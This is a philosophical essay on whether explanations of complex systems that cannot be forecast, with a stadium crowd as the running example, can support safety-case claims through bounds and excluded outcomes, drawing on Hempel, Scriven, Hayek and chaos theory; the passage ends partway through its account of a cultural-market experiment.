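# Explanation without prediction in complex systems, and what it can support in a safety case

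## Safety cases and complex systems: the question

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The company that runs a nuclear plant or an oil platform writes one, and a regulator examines it. Public safety now also depends on complex systems, which have many interacting parts whose joint behaviour nobody can work out by studying each part separately. Examples include crowds, power grids, markets and populations of software agents. People who study such systems can often explain how the collective behaviour arises without being able to predict what the system will do next. The question is whether they can still claim that it is safe.

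### The terms, with a stadium crowd as the example

When a football match ends, several thousand people leave their seats, pass through a row of doors onto a concourse and go down a staircase to the street. Each person is easy to understand, because they want to get home and walk about as fast as the person in front allows. The crowd is still a complex system, because whether the concourse jams depends on how people get in one another's way, which no study of a single spectator would show.

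Scholars have no standard definition of a complex system, as Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) note in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a review of the limits of forecasting. They place such systems between a mechanical clock, whose parts interact so simply that people can predict it accurately, and a roll of dice. Size has little to do with complexity. In *Safer Complex Systems*, McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021) give the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. They also give a stricter definition, in which some of the system's behaviour is unpredictable even from knowledge of the parts and their interactions. That seems too strong, because anyone with the rules and the starting grid can compute the Game of Life step by step. And if the parts and their interactions did not account for the whole, a safety engineer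 would have no explanation to build on.

The relevant kind of explanation here is mechanistic, meaning that it describes how parts, their activities and their arrangement produce a phenomenon. In the stadium, for example, the doors might let people onto the concourse faster than the stairs take them down. People at the back keep walking because they cannot see the top of the stairs, while those in front have nowhere to go. The space between people shrinks until they can no longer move freely, and a crush begins. Another well-known example is the phantom traffic jam, which forms and dissolves without an accident or roadworks. Xu and colleagues count it among the puzzles that research on complex systems has solved, the explanation being that stop-and-go waves travel through the traffic and produce the jam.

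A point prediction states beforehand that a specific event will occur at a specific time or place, such as "Someone will fall on the third flight of stairs at 9.52 tonight." The account of the crush yields no such prediction. McDermid and colleagues remark that even in hindsight it is often hard to determine precisely why a crowd of protesters turned into a riot, since the cause may lie in the crowd's own dynamics or in an outside shock.

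A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, such as a wet step or a concourse that fills faster than it empties. An inspector who walks the stairs will find the wet step, but could approve every step and door and still miss the problem with the concourse. McDermid and colleagues use the term systemic failure for a failure of the whole system that is not due to a fault in one of its parts. They exclude an accident in which a badly made brake seizes and a tyre bursts on landing, but include the failures of the Boeing 737 MAX, where the unsafe behaviour emerged from a system that included the pilots. Certifying each part of a complex system is therefore not enough to make a safety case for the whole.

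That leaves the bound, a claim that an outcome cannot occur, or occurs with at most a stated probability, under stated assumptions. Some invented figures will show how one works. Suppose that the doors pass at most 200 people a minute, that the concourse never holds more than 300 while the stairs are flowing, and that stewards shut the doors within three minutes of any blockage. Then the number of people on the concourse is at most

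300 + 3 × 200 = 900,

and if the concourse measures 450 square metres, the average density never exceeds two people per square metre. Nobody had to know who would leave early or why the stairs might block.

The stewards will sometimes be late. If the stairs block on average once in ten matches, and the stewards are late for one blockage in a thousand, the count can exceed 900 in at most one match in ten thousand. This probabilistic bound, like the earlier one, no longer holds if someone wedges a door open. Both bounds also limit only the average density over the whole floor. People bunch at the head of the stairs, so a crush is still possible there even when the average is two people per square metre. To rule that out, an engineer needs a further argument about the head of the stairs.

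### Where safety cases come from

The method began in the British nuclear industry. *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) traces it to the country's most serious nuclear accident, at Windscale in the late 1950s, and to the safety regulations that the government set up afterwards. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its formal introduction to 1965, citing the Nimrod Review, a British inquiry into the loss of a military aircraft. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* (1965), which consolidated two earlier Acts, is still the basis for licensing. According to *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, nobody may operate a nuclear installation without a licence, and a standard licence condition requires the holder to produce an adequate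 safety case.

Other industries adopted safety cases after disasters of their own. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed the practice in six British industries. In the petrochemical industry, the 1976 accident at a chemical works in Seveso, Italy, led to legislation on major accidents, and the inquiry into the 1988 explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform led to a formal safety-case requirement offshore. The Ministry of Defence followed in 1996. Over the same period, regulators moved from prescribing technical requirements, which manufacturers met in order to claim safety, to more often setting goals and leaving the operator to demonstrate that the system meets them. An operator can meet a list of requirements without much idea of how the plant behaves, but showing that the risks are under control means saying why they are, and a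 good part of the answer will be an explanation of how the system works.

Whoever writes the case also carries the burden of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe until someone gives convincing arguments that it is not. Buhl, Sett and colleagues want to extend the method to the most capable AI models, but Feakins and colleagues dispute the present form of that extension. Buhl, Sett and colleagues also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

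*The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, divides the reasoning in a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that someone can show to be true or false with appropriate confidence. The guide's example is that reactor fuel keeps its integrity, and so contains radioactive fission products, in normal operation and in the faults that designers anticipate. Evidence is the facts behind the claim, such as calculations, test results and operating experience. The argument gives the reasons why the evidence supports the claim, along with any assumptions and limits.

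For the concourse, the claim would be that no more than 900 people ever stand there. The evidence would include the width of the doors, timed counts of people passing through them, and records of drills in which the stewards had to shut them. The argument would consist of the calculation above and the explanation of how a concourse fills. Without that explanation, nothing would connect the evidence about the doors to the claim about the crowd.

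All of that evidence comes from the past, but the claim covers future evenings. The Office for Nuclear Regulation describes a safety case as a document that "takes account of experience from the past, is written in the present" and sets expectations for the future. The gap between past experience and future operation is wide for a new plant, because the designers start the case before construction begins. At that stage it can be little more than a statement of intent, and later versions have to cover the future as far as decommissioning.

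A good safety record by itself is weak support for a safety case. The Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management* (2013) warns hospitals that if they count errors and injuries without understanding whether good results came by design or by luck, they may end up with a false sense of safety. According to the Nimrod Review, as reported in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, an analyst who looked only at past incidents could have called the space shuttle Challenger safe the day before it broke up in 1986, and Piper Alpha safe the day before it exploded. These disasters show that a clean record can mislead, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because they were picked in hindsight.

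### Forecasting an outcome and excluding one

A claim about the future seems to require a prediction, but people lack predictions for complex systems. McDermid and colleagues write that it is hard to understand beforehand how such a system will react to an intervention, and that it may react differently to the same intervention the next time. Often people can learn how it responds only by watching it and, to an extent, by simulating it. An engineer might conclude from this that nobody can write a safety case for a complex system.

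The conclusion would be too quick, because a safety claim needs less than a forecast. Write Ω for the set of all the courses that an evening at the stadium could take, and U for those courses in which somebody comes to harm. A forecaster picks out one course from Ω and states that it will happen. The safety engineer states only that the actual course will lie outside U or, more modestly, that

P(U) ≤ ε

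for some small number ε. A perfect forecast would settle the matter, since anyone who knew the course of the evening could check whether it falls in U. But the engineer can do without it. If she can show that the layout and the rules keep every possible course out of U, she has her claim, and she may have no idea which of the remaining courses the evening will take.

Regulators already set their requirements this way. McDermid and colleagues report that the target for civil aircraft is no more than one catastrophic event per billion flying hours. Manufacturers don't have to predict when one will happen. In nuclear power, the Office for Nuclear Regulation focuses most on accidents that could release radioactivity too early for people to take protective action, or cause a large release, meaning one that requires off-site protective action with no limit in time or area. The operator should show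 that any sequence of events leading to such a release is physically impossible or extremely unlikely "with a high degree of confidence". The regulator's draft also gives figures for accidents that kill 100 people or more. It regards the risk from a site as unacceptable above one in 100,000 per year, and its inspectors stop asking for improvements once the risk is below one in ten million.

A design in which the harm cannot happen is even better. The Office for Nuclear Regulation suggests keeping as little of a dangerous substance on site as the work allows. A tank that holds ten litres cannot spill more than ten, and we can be sure of that without a theory of when tanks leak.

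A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, and the safety case's failure had little to do with forecasting. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the Nimrod Review, told an audience of engineers that because of design flaws and modifications going back to the 1960s, fuel could at any time have reached pipes at 400 degrees, in a bay with no fire suppression. The people who wrote the safety case in 2004 and 2005 missed this. To catch it, they needed to ask whether anything kept the fuel off the pipes, which did not require predicting the date of a fire. Haddon-Cave also repeated advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety researchers at York. Since no system is absolutely safe, they advised, a safety case should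 argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe". This advice steers safety case writers towards setting a bound for each hazard that matters.

A bound is still hard to establish, and in one respect harder than a forecast. Someone who forecasts "no crush tonight" before every match will almost always be right, but gives nobody a reason to feel safe. The engineer's bound must also hold on nights when conditions are dangerous. It is also a statement about the future, and if it contains a probability, it is a sort of prediction about how often something happens over many matches. But the engineer does not have to predict whether a crush will happen at a particular match. This helps with complex systems if Xu and colleagues are right that people can work out the overall statistical laws of how such a system responds even where they cannot predict the strength of a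 single response.

### From explanation to safety claim

An engineer takes several steps to get from an explanation of the crowd to a claim about the concourse, and can go wrong at any of them. First, the explanation should be true. Plausible accounts of past events are easy to produce, and Xu and colleagues hold that an explanation gets much of its credibility from predicting something, a view that philosophers and scientists dispute. Then someone has to work out what can still be known about a system whose course nobody can forecast. On the concourse, this is the number of people per minute and the density of the crowd, but not where each person will stand.

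The engineer can try to derive limits from such quantities and from the way the system is put together, as in the calculation with the doors and the stewards. Some limits rule an event out, while others concern what happens after a first failure, such as how many other people go down if one person falls. A hundred evenings without incident should raise confidence, but how much depends on whether there is a reason to expect the next hundred to be like them. An explanation may supply that reason.

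Ω also omits some courses of events. The calculation for the concourse does not account for a fire in a food kiosk, or for the steward who chained a gate shut to keep out people without tickets. An engineer's proof that no listed course ends in harm does not cover the unlisted ones, so she must deal with them in some other way. She must then set out the whole argument so that a sceptical assessor can challenge each step.

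Populations of AI agents are a current test of whether anyone can explain a complex system without being able to predict it. McDermid and colleagues expect even small systems that use machine learning to be complex, especially if they keep learning in operation. In a population of agents that keep learning, the parts that an explanation starts from may change while the system runs.

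## Must an explanation be able to predict?

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published the theory of explanation from which most later work on the subject starts. They held that an explanation of an event is complete only if the same information, had it been available earlier, would have let someone predict the event. An engineer who can explain how a crowd crush forms, but cannot say whether one will form tonight, would not have met this standard. Few philosophers still accept the theory in its original form, but the arguments over it help distinguish several kinds of prediction that an explanation can support. A safety claim needs only some of them.

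### Explanation as an argument

Hempel and Oppenheim treated an explanation as a deduction. Its premises are particular facts, C₁ to Cₖ, and general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ, and its conclusion E states that the event happened:

C₁, …, Cₖ, L₁, …, Lᵣ, therefore E.

At least one law must be needed to derive E. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel uses an example from the philosopher John Dewey. While washing dishes, Dewey took some glasses out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles came out from under the rims, grew, stopped and shrank back. The glasses had trapped cool air, which warmed up, expanded and pushed the soap film outwards until the glass and air cooled again. The facts here include the puddle on the plate and the temperature of the suds, and the laws include those for the expansion of gases.

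Anyone who had known the premises in time could have used the same deduction to predict the bubbles. On this view, an explanation and a prediction are the same argument and differ only in whether the speaker already knows the outcome. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis.

The history of physics offers some good cases for the view that an explanation must be able to predict. Evangelista Torricelli wanted to explain why a suction pump cannot raise water more than about 34 feet. He supposed that the air has weight and that this weight pushes the water up the pipe. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the air should hold up a column of only about 2.4 feet, and it did. A few years later Pascal's brother-in-law carried a column of mercury up a mountain, the Puy-de-Dôme, and found that it shortened as he climbed, which makes sense if there is less air above to push.

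Hempel added that even an astronomer who predicts where Mars will be next month has to assume that no unexpected comet will hit it in the meantime. Neither the laws of motion nor today's observations supply that premise, so the prediction is conditional on nothing interfering. The limit of 900 people on the concourse is conditional in the same way, since it assumes that nobody wedges a door open.

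By 1965 Hempel had divided the symmetry thesis into two claims. He left open whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, but he still defended the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. He argued that a proper answer to why an event happened must give good grounds for believing that it did happen, with certainty or at least reasonable probability.

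### Predicting without explaining

The barometer is the standard example of a prediction that explains nothing. A falling barometer is a good sign of rain, and Douglas points out in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009) that the inference can even be written as a deduction from a regularity. But the barometer does not explain the rain, because low atmospheric pressure both moves the needle and helps to bring the rain.

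Hempel discussed a similar case, the whitish spots inside the cheeks that appear before the other symptoms of measles. A doctor who sees them can predict the fever, but would not say that the child has a fever because of the spots. Hempel thought the case might not be a counterexample. He suggested that injecting a little virus into the cheek might produce the spots without the disease, in which case the rule that measles follows the spots would be reliable but not a law.

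That reply doesn't help with the flagpole example, which Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* presents among the standard objections. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the sun's elevation and the laws of light, and the deduction explains the length. We can also deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow. Both deductions use genuine laws, but nobody thinks that a pole is ten metres high because of its shadow. Philosophers disagree about what the second deduction lacks. One natural answer is that an explanation should run from causes to effects.

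The difference matters for safety because changing something that predicts an accident may not prevent the accident. Jamming the needle of the barometer will not keep the rain off. Suppose a stadium manager notices that crushes tend to occur after the kiosks sell out early. He could treat an early sell-out as a warning and put extra stewards on duty, but he has no reason to think that stocking more food would prevent a crush.

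### Explaining without predicting

The philosopher Michael Scriven attacked the claim Hempel still defended, that an explanation must be able to predict. His best-known example, from 1959, is paresis, a brain disease that only people with syphilis develop. If a mayor has paresis and someone asks why, the doctor answers that he had untreated syphilis, and most of us accept the answer. Yet a doctor who had known about the syphilis years earlier should have predicted that the mayor would not develop paresis, because most people with syphilis never do.

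Hempel replied that only people who buy a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but nobody thinks that buying a ticket explains why a man won. Something else must distinguish the few patients who fall ill. He illustrated a fuller explanation with skin cancer. Strong ultraviolet light causes cancer in some people but not others, perhaps because only some are sensitive to it. If we have no test for sensitivity, we may learn that a patient was sensitive only when the cancer appears. Exposure and sensitivity together still explain the cancer, and anyone who had known about both beforehand could have predicted it.

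Hempel calls such an explanation "self-evidencing" because the event it explains is part of the only evidence for one of its premises. Accident inquiries often produce explanations of this kind. In another of Scriven's examples, a bridge collapses, and the investigators rule out an excessive load and outside damage and find signs of metal fatigue. They know that the fatigue was bad enough to bring the bridge down because the bridge came down.

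I think Hempel's reply succeeds, but it makes his thesis much less useful in practice. The thesis is now that someone who had all the premises could have predicted the collapse. The investigators learned one of those premises from the collapse itself, so they may have a good explanation and still be unable to predict which bridge will fall next.

The exchange about paresis leaves out a strong prediction. If syphilis is the only cause of paresis, a person who never catches syphilis will never have paresis. Doctors can be sure of this even though they cannot tell which infected patients will develop the disease, and it holds whoever wins the argument. Hempel may be right that a necessary condition is too weak to explain an event, but we can still rule out the event wherever the condition is absent, and a safety case needs that sort of statement.

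Scriven's other main example was evolutionary biology, in which he thought scientists explain the past without trying to predict. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin observed that no scientist had ever used Darwin's theory to predict a new species. Hempel answered by separating the story of evolution from the theory of mutation and natural selection. The story includes the appearance and later extinction of the dinosaurs, but doesn't explain either. The theory can help to explain the extinction if one adds many hypotheses about the dinosaurs' surroundings and competitors. With those hypotheses, one could also have predicted the extinction, at least as a probability. Hempel suspected that people overestimate how much detail the theory explains.

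Douglas's answer is simpler: evolutionary theory makes plenty of predictions. It predicts which kinds of fossils we should find in rocks of a given age and how closely the genes of different species should resemble each other. It also predicts that we will never find a human skeleton alongside a Tyrannosaurus, even though nobody could have foreseen either species. She counts a claim as a prediction if the person making it does not yet know whether it is true, so claims about bones buried for millions of years can qualify.

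### Events that happen by chance

Norwood Russell Hanson, also writing in 1959, took his counterexample from quantum physics. Quantum theory does not allow anyone to predict when a given unstable atom will emit a particle, but Hanson held that a physicist can explain the emission completely once it has happened.

Hempel denied that the explanation of a radioactive emission is complete. The laws of radioactive decay give the emission the same probability whether a physicist calculates it before or after the event. Adding the emission itself to the premises afterwards would make the explanation circular. The laws therefore support a probabilistic explanation and an equally probabilistic prediction, which preserves the symmetry between explanation and prediction.

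That seems correct, but it causes trouble for Hempel's own standard, which asks an explanation to give good grounds for expecting the event. Take carbon-14, whose half-life is about 5,730 years. The chance that a particular atom decays within a given year is

1 − 2^(−1/5730) ≈ 0.00012,

or about one in 8,300. When one does decay, nothing in the physics gave anybody grounds to expect it that year. By Hempel's standard the decay has no explanation at all. Richard Jeffrey and Wesley Salmon, as Kitcher reports, objected to the standard on the ground that there seem to be good explanations of improbable events.

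The same law is much more informative about a large sample. About 121,000 of a billion carbon-14 atoms will decay in a year, with a standard deviation of about 350, so we can practically exclude a count below 119,000 or above 123,000. We can therefore know almost nothing about each part of a system and still set tight limits on the whole. The calculation works because each atom decays independently of the rest. Spectators on a concourse affect one another, and one person's fall makes the next more likely, so an engineer cannot simply multiply a person's chance of falling by the number of people.

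### Hayek's pattern predictions

The economist Friedrich Hayek built his account of social science on this difference. In *The Pretence of Knowledge*, the text of his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek (1989) adopts the mathematician Warren Weaver's distinction between unorganised and organised complexity. Where complexity is unorganised, as with atoms, we can use frequencies instead of facts about individuals. In organised complexity, the result also depends on how the individuals connect, so to predict a particular event we would need full information about each of them, which we hardly ever have.

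Hayek gives the example of a ball game between players of about equal skill. To predict the result, we would have to know their attention, their perceptions and the state of their hearts, lungs and muscles at every moment. But someone who knows the rules of various games will soon recognise which one the players are playing, and will know what kinds of action to expect and not to expect. Hayek calls this a pattern prediction, a statement about the general character of what will happen but not the particular events.

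In a more formal example, economists can write equations that connect the prices and quantities of all goods in a market. The equations would yield every price if all the numbers were filled in. Vilfredo Pareto, one of the founders of the method, called it absurd to suppose that anyone could collect them all. Hayek adds that some sixteenth-century Spanish scholars had already concluded that only God could know the mathematical price. Economists therefore have only the form of the equations, which describes how prices are related without giving any of them. Hayek calls what such a theory provides an "explanation of the principle".

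Scheall notes in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* that Hayek regarded explanation and prediction as inseparable, so his view is not a defence of explanation without prediction. When data are insufficient, both become less specific. An economist who can predict only the general pattern of prices can explain only that pattern, not why bread costs what it does today.

Hayek called pattern predictions a second best, but insisted that observation can refute them. He thought that distorted prices and wages caused unemployment, and said he would be proved wrong if a general rise in wages caused no unemployment while the money supply stayed the same. In the same lecture, he conceded that nobody could test the theory statistically, because nobody can measure how far actual prices are from the undistorted ones. An engineer should want her pattern predictions to be about quantities she can measure, because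 otherwise she will not find out when they fail.

### Missing data and missing theory

Hayek mostly blamed vague predictions on missing data: the theory includes every relevant quantity, but nobody can find all their values. Scheall points out that the theory itself may also be incomplete, because nobody realises that a certain quantity matters or how it connects with the others. He calls this the theory problem. Where it exists, even complete data would not yield a precise prediction.

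A safety claim can tolerate a good deal of missing data. The engineer at the stadium has no idea how many people will pass through the doors between 9.40 and 9.41. She knows that the number is at most 200, and her limit of 900 people holds for every number up to that. Missing theory is far more dangerous. Suppose that a passage from the upper tier also leads onto the concourse, that it lets in 100 people a minute until the stewards close it along with the doors, and that she left it off her plan. The limit is then

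300 + 3 × (200 + 100) = 1,200,

and she could have counted people at the doors for years without discovering the mistake.

Scheall also proposes judging how much a theory predicts by how many possible events it rules out. A theory that rules out none has degree 0, and one that rules out all but one has degree 1, which amounts to a precise prediction. He gives no formula, and argues that philosophers cannot settle in general whether a full theory with few data predicts more than a partial theory with many.

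For safety, which events a theory rules out matters more than how many. Suppose an evening could unfold in 1,000 ways, ten of them harmful. One theory rules out 998 of these, leaving one harmful and one harmless. A second theory rules out only the ten harmful ones. On Scheall's measure, the first theory is almost perfect and the second is close to worthless. Yet only the second, if true, supports the claim that the evening will be safe.

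Any such theory also depends on the system keeping its structure. Pattern predictions about a football match, for example, no longer apply once the crowd has run onto the pitch. Scheall observes that a full theory would have to cover how far the quantities and connections can change before the order is replaced by another or breaks down.

### Why explanations still have to face tests

After philosophers gave up the symmetry thesis, many stopped discussing prediction in connection with explanation. Douglas thinks they went too far. She notes that the 1948 paper contained a paragraph saying that explanation matters because it helps us anticipate and control events. Hempel left the paragraph out when he reprinted the paper in 1965, and Douglas wants to bring the idea back without the strict logic.

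She proposes that an explanation need not have been able to predict the event it explains, but it should help us think of other predictions that we can check. Torricelli's account of the pump did this when it led him to the mercury experiment. An explanation that yields no testable prediction is, in her view, scientifically suspect. She mentions Kipling's stories about how the leopard got its spots and the elephant its trunk, which are full of causes but don't help us predict anything about other animals.

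Part of the reason for this rule is psychological. Douglas cites the philosopher J. D. Trout, who argued that the feeling of understanding can come from hindsight and overconfidence. After an accident, the chain of events seems obvious even to people who would never have thought of it beforehand. A prediction that can fail is a check on that feeling. It also prevents people from adjusting a theory to fit the result, because they haven't seen the result yet.

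The account of the crush passes her test. If people jam because the doors let them in faster than the stairs take them down, then either narrowing the doors or widening the stairs should prevent the jam, and density should rise first at the head of the stairs. Stadium staff can check all this in a drill and still not know whether there will be a crush on Saturday. Her test sets only a minimum, because an explanation can yield several true predictions without predicting what matters for safety, just as no one could tell from Torricelli's success with mercury whether a particular pump will burst.

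Northcott, in *Prediction, history and political science*, gives a reason for testing explanations that applies especially to systems outside the laboratory. An election win usually has many plausible explanations, and the result fits them all, so it cannot show which is correct. Pundits can easily explain five past elections, but few can correctly predict five. Tossing a coin will predict one two-way race correctly half the time, but five in a row only once in 32 attempts on average.

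A correct forecast does not always confirm an explanation, though. Northcott distinguishes simple prediction, which aims only at the outcome, from scientific prediction, which tests a particular theory, often by working out what happens when one factor changes and the others stay fixed. A pollster may predict every election correctly without knowing why people vote as they do. Testing the theory that economic growth decides elections would require changing a country's growth while keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do.

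Northcott accepts one alternative to prediction, the detailed work of a historian. Interviews with voters and comparisons between districts can support one explanation of an election result over its rivals. Good accident inquiries work in much the same way, and it would be silly to reject their findings because they predicted nothing. But it is harder to apply the findings elsewhere, because causes in the social world are often what Northcott calls fragile, meaning that a cause which operates in one setting may not operate in the next. A well-known study found that a rise in the minimum wage had increased employment, but economists do not expect the same when the minimum is already very high or the rise is very large. Similarly, an inquiry that correctly explains an accident at one stadium may give little assurance about the safety of another.

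This may apply only partly to engineering. Northcott's definition of the field sciences excludes engineered artefacts, and engineers have an advantage over political scientists because they can build a wall to keep out an outside influence, or fix by design a quantity that would otherwise vary. His own example of success is close to engineering. Before the American government auctioned radio frequencies in the 1990s, the designers tested and simulated the auction extensively instead of relying on theory. But a stadium includes a crowd as well as a building, and the crowd's habits may change from one week to the next even though the width of the doors does not.

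### Predicting by exclusion

*How Computational Models Predict the Behavior of Complex Systems* (Symons and Boschetti, 2012) argues that the understanding a model gives is of little value if the model has no predictive success. The paper is replying to some critics of computer models, who hold that models of complex systems cannot predict and should be valued for the understanding they give. People use such models to decide what to do about the climate or the economy, and nobody can choose sensibly between two plans without some idea of what each would lead to.

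They think the critics ask for the wrong sort of prediction. A model has predictive power if it lets us exclude some possible futures. Nobody can forecast the weather in El Paso in detail beyond five or six days, but its residents can be confident that their pipes won't freeze in August. Geophysicists cannot say when a large earthquake will strike, but they know broadly enough where to expect one to decide which buildings need expensive protection. A casino can predict its long-run takings from roulette, though not a single spin, so well that a departure from the prediction is a sign of cheating.

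These predictions are conditional. A conditional prediction can be tested if its condition holds and someone checks that it does, although some critics say that such predictions are untestable. The danger is that a defender will use the condition as an excuse when the prediction fails. In Scheall's example, a person who believes that all swans are white, and hears about black ones in Australia, can always say that the Australian climate affects birdwatchers' eyesight. Similarly, if a safety claim has the condition that "nothing unusual happens", and nobody has defined "unusual", its defender can dismiss any accident as unusual.

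Symons and Boschetti also argue that computer models are more reliable for prediction than for reconstructing the past. In a model, many different histories can lead to the same state. Hempel had described a simple example, a system with three states in which two always lead to the third. Anyone who sees the system in either of those two can predict the next state with certainty, but nobody who sees it in the third can tell which of the two came before. So a simulation that ends in a crush like last year's shows one way the crush could have happened. To learn whether it happened that way, investigators need other evidence, such as video or witness testimony.

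This argument is limited because Symons and Boschetti assume that the model represents the real process well. An engineer has to show that her own model does too before she can use it to exclude anything.

### What a safety claim needs from an explanation

An explanation may license five kinds of statement about the future. The table gives an example of each from the stadium.

| Kind of statement | Example | Use in a safety claim |
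|---|---|---|
| A specific event | Someone will fall on the third flight at 9.52 tonight | More than the claim needs |
| A probability | The stairs block at about one match in ten | Enough, if it puts a low ceiling on the harm |
| A pattern | People bunch at the head of the stairs | Helpful if the pattern excludes the harm or shows where to look for it |
| An excluded outcome | The concourse never holds more than 900 people | The form of a safety claim |
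| The effect of an intervention | If the stewards shut the doors, the concourse stops filling | Essential wherever the claim relies on a control |

Predicting a specific event usually requires the most facts about the particular evening. Predicting a probability requires fewer, and predicting a pattern can be done without most of them. Ruling out an outcome may require almost none, since the limit on the concourse is the same whoever comes to the match, but that limit has to hold on every evening the claim covers. Predicting the effect of an intervention does not belong on this scale, because the man with the barometer can predict a specific event, rain this afternoon, without knowing anything that would prevent it.

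A safety claim has to rule out an outcome or put an upper limit on a probability. It also has to account for the effects of interventions, because most safety claims depend on somebody or something stepping in, as the limit on the concourse depends on the stewards. Northcott describes two ways to become confident about such an effect. One is a record of successful predictions in a setting stable enough for the record to remain relevant. The other is local knowledge detailed enough to establish that the explanation includes every important cause, that the causes will keep working as they have, and that the result does not depend on details nobody can know.

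Now compare an explanation that fits whatever happens. After a crush, the head of security says that the crowd was in an ugly mood. After a quiet evening with the same teams and the same score, he says that the mood passed. He may be describing something real, but his account is compatible with every course that the evening could have taken. It rules out none of them, so in particular it rules out none of the harmful ones. Nor does it help with probabilities. If the account is equally at home with every outcome, then learning that it is true should leave our estimate of the risk where it was:

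P(harm | the account is true) = P(harm).

The engineer's explanation could turn out to be wrong. If she counts 230 people through the doors in one minute, when her calculation allows for 200, her limit of 900 no longer has a basis. She can find this out on an ordinary match day, before anyone gets hurt.

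## Why a collective can be understood but not forecast

An engineer who can explain a crowd's behavior may still be unable to forecast it, for several reasons. Small measurement errors may grow, or a few chance events early in the evening may determine how it ends. Her calculation may take longer than the evening. If she publishes a forecast, the spectators may react to it. These problems rule out different kinds of knowledge, so what she can still use in a safety claim depends on which of them she faces.

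Xu and colleagues use "predictability" to mean the highest accuracy any forecast of a system could reach. When the best existing method is already close to that limit, improving it is hardly worth the money, even if its forecasts are poor. They also describe a predictable time horizon, the average time for which forecasts stay above a chosen accuracy. Suppose farmers need weather forecasts that are right 80% of the time, and no forecast can be that accurate more than ten days ahead. A large investment in monthly forecasts would then not help them.

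### Small errors that grow

In a chaotic system, two courses of events that start almost alike soon differ completely. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, a review of the physics of forecasting, show how this limits a forecaster. Call the error in her measurement of the starting state δ, and the rate at which errors grow λ. After a time t, the error is about δe^(λt). If she can tolerate an error of Δ, her forecast is useful until the error reaches that size, which happens at

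t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Because of the logarithm, better measurements extend the forecast very little. In the Lorenz system, three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simple model of convection, λ is roughly 0.9. If δ is a thousandth of Δ, the forecast lasts for ln(1,000)/0.9, or about 7.7 time units. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would add only another 7.7.

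The formula is approximate, and strictly it applies only to very small errors. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* replaces λ with a rate that depends on the size of the error. Larger errors should grow more slowly, so the horizon is longer than the formula gives. But as Boffetta and colleagues note, nobody knows the equations of a real system exactly, and that shortens the horizon.

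We can still know quite a lot about a system beyond the forecast horizon. The growth rate λ is usually the same for almost every starting state, so a forecaster can know beforehand how long her forecasts will stay accurate. The system also remains in the same region, although by then it may be almost anywhere within it. For instance, mathematicians can prove that the Lorenz system never leaves a bounded region.

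Boffetta and colleagues also count the courses that an observer could tell apart if she saw the system only at a limited resolution. The number grows exponentially, and for the Lorenz system it grows at about the same rate as the errors. Over ten time units, what looks to her like a single starting state can therefore lead to roughly e⁹, or 8,100, different courses. If the region these courses stay in contains no harmful state, a safety engineer can deal with all of them at once, without predicting which one the system will follow.

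### Early accidents that last

Some systems are unpredictable even without chaos or measurement error. A Pólya urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls fluctuates at first and then settles. Nobody can predict where it will settle, even knowing exactly how the urn works.

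The chance of drawing red, red and blue in that order is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The chance of red, blue and red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. In general, every order of r reds and n − r blues has the same probability, r!(n − r)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(r!(n − r)!) such orders, and multiplying the two gives

P(r reds in n draws) = 1/(n + 1).

After 100 draws, every number of reds from 0 to 100 therefore has a probability of 1/101. In the long run, every final share of reds is equally likely. Large numbers don't make the outcome predictable here, as they did with the carbon atoms, because each draw changes the odds of the next.

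The distribution, however, is known exactly. The chance that red ends up with more than 95% of the balls is 5%. If that outcome were harmful, an engineer could make it less likely by starting the urn with ten balls of each colour instead of one. The first few draws would then have much less influence, and the chance would fall to about six in a billion. She still couldn't forecast red's share, but she would have a very good bound on it.

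In the urn, the distant future becomes easier to forecast as draws accumulate. If 700 of the first 1,000 draws are red, there is a roughly 95% probability that the final share of red will be within about three percentage points of 70%. In a chaotic system, by contrast, forecasting is easy for the near future but hopeless for the distant future.

Social scientists call this path dependence, and it may also affect which conventions a population of language-model agents adopts. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested for it in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The website assigned some visitors to an independent group, who saw only the song and band names. It randomly assigned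 the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero, so the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times.

They ran the experiment twice. The first version showed the songs in a grid in random order. The second listed them from most to least popular, which made the influence of other people stronger. In both versions, popularity was more unequal in the eight worlds than in the independent group, and a song's success was harder to predict. Both effects were larger with the ranked list.

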